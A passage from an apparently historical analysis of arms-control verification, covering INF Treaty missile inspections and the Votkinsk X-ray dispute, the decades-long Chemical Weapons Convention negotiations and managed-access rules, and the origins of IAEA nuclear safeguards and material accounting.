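Two of Lajoie's senior officers wanted to postpone the mock inspections because several team leaders were unavailable and the logistics were not ready. Lajoie insisted that they start on 7 April, at the Greenham Common air base in England. Over roughly the next five weeks, teams rehearsed at all 31 American sites. The people playing Soviet inspectors spoke only Russian, followed the treaty's procedures, used its site diagrams and usually went over the entire site twice. Robert Yablonski, an Air Force officer who escorted inspectors, thought it was in the American interest to make mistakes before the real inspections began.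 The Soviet Union also held rehearsals.

The exercises also tested transport. A host had nine hours to get inspectors to whichever site they named, and scheduled flights could not reliably meet that deadline. Leasing aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year, so the Air Force agreed in April to provide the aircraft.

Another rehearsal, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, showed reporters the limits on inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reports that when a Soviet journalist asked where the nuclear warheads were, the officer in charge of the Pershing programme replied that the treaty did not cover warheads and that he did not have to discuss them.

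**May.** The technical talks had revealed disagreements about what parts of the treaty meant. The Senate put off its final debate until Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had resolved them. On 12 May the two sides signed a note that clarified nine points. Among other things, it allowed a team from each side to measure examples of the other's missiles, so inspectors would not have to rely on the owner's figures. The Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

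Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June. The treaty required a 30-day wait before inspections could begin, and the Americans used it to move teams to Frankfurt and to an air base near Tokyo.

The Soviet side had started even earlier. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a communications centre in each capital to exchange notices of missile launches and so reduce the risk of accidental war. That autumn, before the treaty was signed, the Soviet government put its new centre in charge of the inspections as well.

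The INF Treaty got from signature to inspection in seven months mainly because the technical work and the ratification ran side by side. The US government created an agency, chose inspectors and spent money on them for months without knowing when, or strictly speaking whether, the Senate would consent. Ratification took up 176 of the 206 days, but the Americans could hardly have started inspecting much sooner even if it had been quicker. If the Senate had approved the treaty on 1 April, the right to inspect would have begun before the mock inspections were over.

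### Counting the missiles

The first American team, ten people including Lajoie, landed in Moscow on the morning of 1 July. After the required wait of at least four hours, the team's leader, Lawrence Kelley, named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia as the site to inspect. The Soviets flew the team there within the nine-hour limit. The inspectors started a minute after midnight, Greenwich time, and took about eight of the 24 hours allowed. Both sides then signed a report of what the team had counted.

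Each side could list 200 inspectors for such visits and another 200 for factory monitoring. In 60 days the Americans made 114 inspections, covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. The exception was the missile plant at Votkinsk, where other inspectors were already watching the gate. Soviet teams made 31 inspections over the same period.

These visits established a starting count. Inspectors then watched crews burn, crush, cut up or blow up the missiles. The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them, with American inspectors present each time. By 12 May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, within the treaty's three-year deadline. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) reports about 450 American and 270 Soviet inspections by then, not counting the permanent monitoring at the factories.

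### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

A total ban was simple only if inspectors could recognise a banned missile. Late in the negotiations, the Soviet side announced that it would keep assembling a permitted missile that looked very much like the banned SS-20.

The permitted missile was the SS-25, whose range was too long for the treaty to cover. Workers at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and were now assembling SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar sealed canisters inside railway wagons that also looked alike. Their second stages differed clearly in length, at 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. American inspectors had no right to enter the plant and had to detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed container.

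The negotiators chose portal monitoring, a continuous watch at the factory gate. For up to 13 years, as many as 30 inspectors could live beside the plant, patrol its fence and check everything large enough to contain a banned missile. For reciprocity, Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had stopped making Pershing II rocket motors in 1987.

At Votkinsk the Americans could also choose a missile at random and ask the Soviet side to open its canister, up to eight times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year. If ten of them were SS-20s, inspectors using all eight openings would find at least one about two times in three. If there were only one SS-20, they would miss it nine times out of ten. The openings could discourage large-scale production but could not rule out a few hidden missiles.

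To check every missile, the United States planned to pull each wagon through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which would show the length and diameter of the second stage. It did not consider its monitoring at the plant fully operational without CargoScan. When the inspection agency opened in January 1988, the equipment was still in development and procurement. The inspectors who arrived in July 1988 started with visual checks and hand measurements.

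Ordinary construction work took up some of the long wait that followed. Soviet engineers had to lay foundations and a railway spur and build a wall to block radiation. The Americans had to ship the machinery, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents. In December 1989 the two governments signed detailed rules for using the system, and in January 1990 American experts declared it ready.

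Soviet officials then raised new objections, about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and storing data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The wagon stood in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, for more than a week. On 9 March the plant's officials said they were taking it away. The American commander, Roy Peterson, protested that the Soviet side had denied a treaty right, and had his inspectors photograph the missile and look inside its canister. Two more wagons left the same day after only a manual inspection.

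James Baker, who had succeeded Shultz, protested to Shevardnadze. Delegations from both capitals went to Votkinsk and spent five days on the technical details. They agreed on changes to CargoScan that met the Soviet concerns without making it less useful to the inspectors. It was working by the end of March, 21 months after the first inspections.

Harahan does not explain why the Soviets objected, but the question about tapes suggests that officials feared what a stored image might reveal about the SS-25, one of their most modern missiles. If so, the delay in the last few weeks was at least partly due to distrust, while most of the earlier delay was technical. The crisis also shows how much the regime gained from having people on both sides who could settle such a dispute. The inspectors stayed at the gate throughout, and neither government used the quarrel as a reason to leave the treaty.

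### The treaty's end, and the date it may never have reached

The right to inspect expired in 2001, after 13 years. By then Russia had replaced the Soviet Union as the main party opposite the United States. In February 2007, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, President Vladimir Putin said the treaty no longer served Russia's interests. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

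The INF regime was operating within seven months of signature, and inspections soon became routine. It is much less clear whether the regime ever matured, because its inspectors never uncovered a serious, concealed violation. There may have been none at the places they visited, but they could not inspect unlisted sites or the missiles that some allies owned themselves. West Germany and several East European countries later chose to destroy such missiles, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* confirms that no INF inspectors verified the destruction.

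If the American accusation was right, national technical means did eventually detect a serious violation. Since they were part of the regime, 2014 could count as the year it first proved it could detect one, 26 years after the first inspection. That date depends on accepting a finding that Russia disputed and that the United States no longer had the right to send inspectors to check. Inspections under the old rules might not have helped anyway, since they covered only listed sites and one factory gate, and a new missile could have come from somewhere else.

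## Why did the Chemical Weapons Convention take almost three decades?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. It needed the agreement of dozens of governments and allows inspectors into private factories, whereas the INF Treaty needed only two governments to agree about weapons that only armed forces owned.

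| Date | Step | Years since August 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 1968 | The disarmament conference in Geneva puts chemical weapons on its agenda | 0 |
| 10 April 1972 | A separate treaty on biological weapons opens for signature | 3.7 |
| 17 March 1980 | The conference sets up a working group on chemical weapons | 11.6 |
| April 1984 | The United States presents a draft with inspections "anywhere, anytime" | 15.7 |
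| 1987 | The Soviet Union accepts such inspections | About 19 |
| 3 September 1992 | The conference adopts the text | 24.1 |
| 13 January 1993 | The convention opens for signature in Paris | 24.4 |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention enters into force | 28.7 |
| June 1997 | The first inspections begin | 28.8 |

### Biological weapons go first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, but states could still make and store them. About 40 states also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The subject returned to the agenda after American forces used herbicides and tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam (Bernauer, 1990, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*).

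In 1969 Britain proposed to deal with biological weapons separately, and the United States gave up its own that November. Western governments argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so a country that cheated would gain little and a ban could do without strict verification. Chemical weapons had proved useful in battle, and a ban on them would need on-site inspection, which the Soviet bloc refused. The bloc wanted a single treaty covering both, but gave way in March 1971. The treaty on biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and did not provide for inspectors.

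Bernauer is sceptical that verification problems explain the delay. It was partly political from the start, because many military officers thought gas was useful and wanted to keep it. Their opposition would have held up a chemical ban even if everyone had trusted the Soviet Union.

Three drafts from the 1970s show how much the sides disagreed. The Soviet bloc's 1972 draft offered no international checks beyond consultations and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Japan's 1974 draft suggested that states begin with the chemicals they knew how to monitor and add others as methods improved. Britain's 1976 draft included on-site inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

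The United States and the Soviet Union also held talks from 1976 to 1980. They agreed that the ban should be comprehensive, which ended Japan's idea of starting with a narrower ban. But Moscow insisted that a state could refuse any inspection requested by another, and the talks stopped when relations worsened. In Bernauer's judgement, nobody pursued a ban systematically or with enough determination until 1980, when the conference created its working group. The *CWC timeline* from the Federation of American Scientists dates the group's creation to 17 March.

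### The same plant can make pesticide or nerve agent

The INF Treaty kept inspectors outside the gate even at missile plants, which are few and have one obvious purpose. Chemical weapons, by contrast, come from the same industry as paints, medicines and fertilisers. According to *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the American arms control agency, a German chemist discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Many of the ingredients for such agents, called precursors, also have ordinary commercial uses.

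In the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc proposed to ban all commercial production of methyl-phosphorus compounds, a family of precursors to some nerve agents. The ban would have been fairly simple to check, since any production would have been a violation. Western governments refused because it would have interfered too much with legitimate business.

Sweden suggested in 1985 that negotiators sort chemicals by the risk they posed and set separate production limits and inspection rules for each group. The final treaty does this with three lists. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, Schedule 2 contains precursors with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

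The lists left out plants that made none of the listed chemicals but could easily switch to making them. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) noted that the draft covered only a small fraction of the world's chemical plants. Sweden wanted to add every plant that used one of nine production processes. West Germany wanted inspectors to visit plants chosen at random, but Pakistan objected that such visits could become disguised challenge inspections. The final treaty also requires states to declare larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

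Greco compared chemical inspection with the work of the IAEA, whose inspectors account for only uranium, plutonium and thorium. All three are radioactive, which makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would need a wide range of instruments to find a very large number of substances, and they would work in plants whose owners wanted to hide recipes and production methods from competitors. He thought the convention might carry a greater risk of losing confidential information than any earlier arms control agreement.

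The chemical companies did not block the treaty. Their associations met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, declared their support at a conference in Canberra in 1989 and submitted joint proposals on verification in June 1991. They wanted a written agreement for each plant that set out in advance what inspectors would see. The industry slowed the talks mainly because so much had to be defined, including chemicals, quantities and the handling of secrets. This largely technical problem remained after the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors.

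### "Anywhere, anytime"

US Vice-President George Bush presented a complete draft convention in Geneva in April 1984. Under the draft, any member could request an inspection of another member's government sites on 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. Smithson recalls in *Still Rudderless*, an assessment of the convention two years after it took effect, that the proposal shocked other governments. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union had not carried out even routine inspections of each other's weapons sites.

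The draft did not allow inspections "anywhere, any time", as the slogan had it. Because the Fourth Amendment to the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches, the draft let governments refuse inspections of private premises. It would therefore have exposed much more of the economy in a country where the state owned the factories. In 1986 the United States extended the rule against refusal to private plants that supplied a government. Even when a government could not refuse an inspection, a panel of five countries, including both superpowers, would have had to approve it. *Chem Inspection*, a U.S. Army article, later maintained that "anywhere, any time" had always gone well beyond what the United States intended.

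Soviet opposition to inspections weakened in stages. In 1982 Moscow accepted regular inspections of stockpile destruction. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, it accepted challenge inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. Negotiators then quickly settled much of the text on declaring and destroying weapons, but they needed another five years to finish the convention.

Some of the remaining disputes were about American weapons rather than inspections. The United States was building new binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. Production was behind schedule, so in September 1989 the American government reportedly decided to seek permission to continue it for some years after the convention took effect. It also wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. In May 1991 President Bush gave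 up both the reserve and the right to retaliate with gas. The Heritage Foundation, an American group that opposed the treaty, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that this concession and the retreat from "any time, anywhere" inspections sped up the talks.

### What the trial inspections changed

In 1988 the negotiating states agreed to test the draft procedures on themselves. Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* that by March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had inspected plants of their own. The aim was to learn how to inspect a plant and to get companies used to official visitors. Canada tested the procedures at a pharmaceutical site in Quebec, and France began its trial challenge inspections at an ammunition depot it did not consider particularly sensitive.

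Ross and colleagues analysed more than 40 of these trials and pointed out that they were seriously limited because only citizens of the host country had taken part. The trials could test whether inspectors could follow a plant's records, but not how a host would behave towards foreigners who might be spies. Visits under a separate American-Soviet agreement of 1989 came closer to testing that. In the year to June 1991, Soviet delegations went to seven American sites, including commercial plants belonging to DuPont and Akzo.

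The British trials had the clearest influence on the treaty. Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections, several at military sites. Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, described them in *Inspections on Request* (1990). In the early inspections, the hosts granted access a little at a time. Inspectors would argue for access to a building, find it empty, become more suspicious and demand to see more.

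Britain responded with random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors enter any 20 per cent of the bunkers. The inspectors chose the bunkers, then waited while staff covered sensitive features of the weapons inside, and checked everyone who went in or out to make sure that nobody removed anything. At a factory for nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose 20 per cent. According to Cooper, the inspectors could not work out what the building was for, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

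Cooper thought this freedom of choice practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons. But it has the same weakness as the random canister openings at Votkinsk. Without intelligence on where to look, inspectors who pick eight of 40 zones at random have a 69 per cent chance of finding weapons if five zones contain them, but only 20 per cent if one does.

The trials also taught hosts to prepare. Cooper advised them to decide before any inspection what they absolutely had to hide at each site, perhaps only part of a missile, and to offer more access step by step until they reached that limit. John Walker of the British Foreign Office later said in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, that he had concluded a host could give some form of access to any building, however secret. He also warned hosts against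 being too helpful, since inspectors then suspected their hosts of steering them.

### Washington retreats

On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed weaker rules for challenge inspections. The inspected state would negotiate the boundary of the site with the inspectors, which could take up to six and a half days, and would have the final say.

CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, collects the explanations given at the time. American defence officials reportedly feared that inspectors who analysed vapour from a factory might learn how its workers hardened the special fabric used in Stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. A diplomat in Geneva said the senators who voted billions for secret programmes wanted to know those programmes would be safe. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed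 the talks, estimated that the proposal would cut the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent".

In the INF talks, too, Washington had drawn back from its own demand for inspections after Moscow accepted it. In the chemical talks, the more likely explanation is that the people responsible for secret programmes objected more strongly as the treaty became a real prospect. Washington does not seem to have been simply bluffing, because in September 1989, two years after the Soviet change of policy, its negotiator still described the two countries' positions on challenge inspection as identical.

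The Americans had less evidence for their fears than they could have gathered. Commentators noted that the United States had not yet tested managed access, the rules for shielding secrets during an inspection, at any of its most secret sites. Britain had tested it at secret nuclear sites, with encouraging results, but the inspectors were British and would have had no reason to pass secrets to a foreign government. A trial with foreign inspectors at an aircraft plant would have shown more, but it would also have risked exposing secrets to foreigners, which the Americans wanted to avoid.

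France proposed amendments to strengthen the four-country text, reportedly with the support of the Soviet Union and the other Western states. The final treaty is a compromise under which the inspected state can insist on its own boundary but must still let inspectors into the area the accusing state originally named.

### Managed access, hour by hour

A state that suspects another sends an inspection request to the Executive Council, the treaty's 41-member governing body, and to the director-general of the inspectorate. The inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, which is a strong form of the "red light" rule. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the deadlines that follow, for a site the host has never declared.

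| Hours after the team lands | What the host must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 12 | Begun to record every vehicle leaving the suspected site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested boundary or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | Brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 | Let the team inside the area originally requested |

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and may have five days between that notice and the inspectors' entry. Under the INF Treaty, hosts had only nine hours to bring a team to a site. Once inside, chemical weapons inspectors have up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

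Inspectors can start work before they enter the site. Once they reach its boundary, they may watch the exits, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

If the inspectorate gives the minimum warning and the host uses all the time it is allowed, nobody has to record vehicles leaving the site for the first 24 hours. For up to another 24 hours, the host may keep the record itself. A violator could use this time to remove documents and a small number of shells, but would have much more trouble removing a production line and every trace of what the line had made.

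Before entry, the host briefs the team on the site and points out what it considers sensitive. The inspectors then write a plan, beginning with the least intrusive methods that they think will work, and negotiate over each place they want to see. The host may:

- lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products;
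- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Some of these phrases appear almost word for word in Cooper's article of 1990, which suggests how directly the British trials shaped the text.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If the inspectors suspected that a tank held nerve agent, for example, the host could hide the control panel and the product's recipe but let them test a sample for listed chemicals. The test would show whether the tank held nerve agent without revealing what else was in it. The host may also cite national security or constitutional limits on searches, but not to conceal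 a violation. Inspectors can't force their way in, so a violator can still refuse access, and they would then report what it had refused to show them.

### Four years from signature to inspection

At the signing ceremony, 130 states signed the convention within two days, according to ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy. But the convention could take effect only 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, and not before January 1995. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, more than two years too late to meet that earliest date. The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect with 87 members.

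Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission in The Hague had to create the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, says the Commission's first task was to write detailed operating procedures. The treaty text had left much to settle. In 1991, Ross and colleagues had found that nobody could reliably estimate the cost of the inspectorate, because the procedures, equipment and number of sites were undecided. Estimates at the time for inspecting the same plant ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five.

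The answers determined whom to hire and how to train them. Checking a weapons store meant counting munitions and testing their contents, while inspecting a commercial plant required people who could read production records and follow the flow of materials. Destruction plants needed inspectors on site for as long as they operated, perhaps 10 to 20 at each. Challenge inspections would draw on the same staff, so the OPCW had to train them for that work before anyone requested one. It also needed interpreters, which the national trials had not needed.

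Equipment caused trouble even after the commission had finished. Smithson reports that inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter to one early inspection in the United States. Their hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been approved equipment. On another occasion, American officials turned equipment away because the sealing tape on it had a different name from the one on the approved list.

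The first inspections began about five weeks after entry into force because, as with the INF Treaty, technical preparation had taken place during ratification. The negotiators evidently expected preparation to take about two years, since they did not allow the treaty to enter into force sooner. The rest of the delay seems to have been political, although it is hard to know whether the inspectorate would have been ready in January 1995.

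### Missing declarations and slow destruction

By June 1999 the inspectorate had made more than 500 inspections in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants. But inspectors plan routine visits using members' declarations, and many members missed the deadline of 30 days after joining. Smithson found that only a little over 90 of the roughly 125 members had submitted declarations by March 1999, and that some of these were incomplete or inaccurate.

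The most conspicuous gap was in the United States, which had declared its military sites but not its chemical industry. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and government agencies then argued over who would do what. The government proposed rules for companies in July 1999 (Federal Register, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, 1999) and issued them that December, 32 months after the convention took effect. Until then, inspectors could not routinely inspect the American chemical industry. Smithson reports that China, France, Germany and Italy were among the states that threatened to stop inspections of their own plants until the United States complied. Her essay is openly critical and relies partly on anonymous interviews, but the dates of the law and the regulations support her main complaint.

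Destroying the weapons took far longer than planned. The treaty allowed ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Much of the delay was technical. The Soviet stockpile was 40,000 tonnes, according to a news chronology published with Cooper's article, and Bernauer noted in 1989 that the Soviet Union had no plant for destroying it. Inspectors could watch over the weapons until their owners destroyed them, so the delay did not mean that inspection had failed.

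The OPCW has a continuing problem keeping skilled inspectors. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) put the number of inspectors at about 100 and found that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, the most disputed measure in the negotiations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" seven years after Syria joined the convention.

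Governments may never have requested a challenge inspection because the threat of one deters violations. A government that might have to admit inspectors at 12 hours' notice has a reason not to build a secret plant, and if every government reasons this way, there is nothing to inspect. John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, called challenge inspections a deterrent in 2002. But the absence of requests is also consistent with violators never having worried about being inspected.

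The other reading is that governments have let the measure fall into disuse. By 2002, Tucker writes, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. If deterrence were the whole explanation, there should have been few serious suspicions. Some of these accusations may have been propaganda, but a government that believed its own could have requested an inspection to test it.

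According to Tucker, governments have reason not to request a challenge inspection because the request can expose the intelligence behind it and provoke a retaliatory request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not use challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. Better instruments or more inspectors would do little to reduce these risks to the accuser.

Disuse therefore explains the record better than deterrence does, although challenge inspections may have discouraged some undiscovered violations. Tucker also reports a fear that challenge inspections would lose their deterrent effect if nobody used them soon. But he thought a badly conducted first inspection could also damage the convention, which gives a cautious government another reason to wait.

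## Why did nuclear safeguards need half a century to look for hidden sites?

The IAEA has demanded something like a challenge inspection, which no government has ever requested under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 1993 it insisted on seeing two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and in March gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them. By then the IAEA had been inspecting declared nuclear plants for about 30 years, and governments had spent about 17 years before that arguing over whether and how to inspect them.

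| Date | Step | Years since November 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for safeguards | 0 |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan | 0.6 |
| 8 December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an international atomic agency | 8.1 |
| 1957 | The IAEA starts work | About 12 |
| 31 January 1961 | The IAEA's board adopts the first safeguards rules | 15.2 |
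| 1962 | The first inspection takes place, in Norway | About 17 |
| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force | 24.3 |
| 10 March 1971 | A committee completes the model agreement for NPT inspections | 25.3 |
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme | About 46 |
| 1992 | IAEA analysts find that North Korea's declaration is false | About 47 |
| 15 May 1997 | The board approves the Additional Protocol | 51.5 |

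### From the Baruch Plan to a reactor near Oslo

Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces the idea of safeguards to a joint declaration by the American, British and Canadian leaders in November 1945. They offered to share basic nuclear science with other countries, but only once there were enforceable safeguards against its use in weapons. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then studied what such safeguards would require. In its March 1946 report, the committee concluded that inspectors could not enforce safeguards if each government ran its own nuclear industry. It proposed an international authority that would own or operate every plant that could produce material for a bomb, and license and inspect the rest.

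Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should have a veto. Within days, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The two governments had the same disagreement about the order in the test-ban talks of the 1950s.

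The Baruch Plan had little chance, whatever its merits. Stalin had ordered his own bomb programme in August 1945 and did not intend to let the Americans keep the only nuclear weapons while a new authority was being set up. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a more modest system in which governments would report on their nuclear programmes and admit inspectors. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes it as similar to the system that most countries accepted 20 years later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. The UN commission gave up in 1949, after some 200 sessions.

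The United States tried to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons by withholding information and buying nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. This had failed by 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. That December, President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that the nuclear powers contribute material to a common pool for peaceful use, run by an international agency. Eighty-one countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956. The statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", at least for projects that the agency supported.

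The IAEA opened in 1957 with "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to Fischer, who helped negotiate its statute and then worked there for more than 20 years. Uranium was plentiful, so countries did not need the agency's pool of it. They usually got their reactors and fuel directly from the United States, which sent its own inspectors.

American policy in Europe weakened the agency further. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European countries, inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general and an American, protested to Eisenhower, but the State Department cared more about strengthening Western Europe and tying West Germany to it. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for nearly two decades. According to Fischer, it also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support safeguards,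 which was to keep watch on West Germany. Moscow sided with India and other critics, who tried in 1958 to stop the agency from setting up a safeguards division.

The safeguards system got started when Canada supplied three tons of uranium for a Japanese research reactor and Japan asked the IAEA to safeguard the reactor. The agency's board took several days in January 1959 to agree on terms for this one reactor, so its staff proposed general rules. A group of experts under the Norwegian physicist Gunnar Randers finished a draft in less than three months in early 1960, but the agency's political bodies took nearly ten more months to approve it. The rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors.

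Another document, from June 1961, set out how inspectors should behave. A government could reject any inspector, was entitled to at least a week's notice, and could set the route inspectors took into the country. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreigners to what were then their most advanced laboratories.

The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962, when inspectors checked the design of a "zero power" reactor, which runs at too low a power to produce useful energy. The IAEA's *Safeguard Symposium 2022 Ministerial Panel* (2022) and the head of Norway's nuclear regulator, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, confirm the country and year. The reactor was almost certainly NORA, at Kjeller near Oslo. The IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Relating to a Project* (1961) contains the agreements for a joint research programme there, and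 Physics Today's *Joint Norwegian—IAEA Project* (1962) reported in March 1962 that the reactor had just opened. Safeguards are sometimes dated from 1959, when the board approved the terms for the Japanese reactor.

Technical problems caused very little of the wait until 1962. Checking the layout of a small reactor required no new instruments, and the experts had written the rules in a few weeks. For most of that time, the great powers either disagreed about nuclear control altogether or preferred arrangements that excluded the agency.

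The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to IAEA safeguards in June 1963 and began supporting them. Its representative startled the agency's board by saying that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow regretted having helped China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the main reason for the change was West Germany's growing nuclear industry, even though the IAEA could not yet inspect it.

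With both superpowers in favour, the IAEA's board extended the rules to large reactors, then to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and by 1968 to plants that make new fuel. The United States also began handing its own inspection duties to the agency. Nearly all the countries concerned objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and did not know who might replace them. By mid-1970 the IAEA had agreements with 32 states. Most of these agreements covered particular reactors or shipments of fuel, so a government could build another plant next door without violating its agreement.

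### A model agreement in nine months

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, but required all other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, regards this requirement as the start of the IAEA's far-reaching inspection role. The first members had to begin negotiating their agreements with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, so the agency quickly needed a model text.

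A committee open to all IAEA members first met on 12 June 1970. Forty-eight states took part, and they finished the document, INFCIRC/153, just under nine months later. It is still the basis of nuclear inspection in most countries. The committee could work fast because much of the technical preparation was done. Since 1967, experts had been studying how to track material through a whole national industry, and the agency's staff had tried out a draft in talks with Finland. Inspectors also had some practice with difficult plants. In 1967, ten of them followed ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State, and less than 0.3 per cent of the material remained unaccounted for.

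West Germany, its Euratom partners and Japan wanted narrow safeguards. They had large civil nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so inspectors would spend most of their time at these countries' plants. Competitors in the United States, Britain and France would be exempt, or open only the plants they chose. A German or Japanese company could lose trade secrets and working time to inspections that its rivals could avoid. The Euratom countries also had their own inspectors and saw little need for a second set.

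Engineers at the German nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe proposed reducing the burden by having inspectors measure the flow of material at a few well-chosen places, preferably with instruments, so that they would not need to go through the rest of the plant. The Euratom delegations got this into the text. Routine inspections would cover only nuclear material, only where the state had declared it, and only at "strategic points" agreed in advance.

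Japan had proposed that the IAEA check only whether each government was running its own system of control properly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada insisted that the agency make its own measurements, and they prevailed. The text also allowed a "special inspection" anywhere in the country if the state's information was not enough for the agency to do its job. The state had to consent, but if it refused, the agency's board could order it to comply and report it to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which was arguing for access to other countries' plants, did not offer any of its own for inspection until 1982.

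Getting the industrial countries to join required a narrower system for routine inspections. Japan and the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the NPT until they knew what inspections they would face. The Euratom countries proposed that their own inspectors do the work while the IAEA made spot checks. The IAEA refused, but agreed to coordinate its visits with Euratom's and to make fewer of them. West Germany ratified in 1975, and IAEA safeguards under the treaty took legal effect there in February 1977 and in Japan that December. The model agreement had taken nine months to write, but more than six years passed before safeguards based on it took effect in the countries that had done most to shape it.

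### How inspectors balance the books

The accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. Each plant is divided into one or more "material balance areas", and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals the operator stops work and measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and make measurements of their own. The figure they look at is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

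Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel reports the following for a year.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 |
| Receipts | 1,000 |
| Shipments | 980 |
| Stock that should remain | 120 |
| Stock measured at the end of the year | 116 |
| Unaccounted for | 4 |

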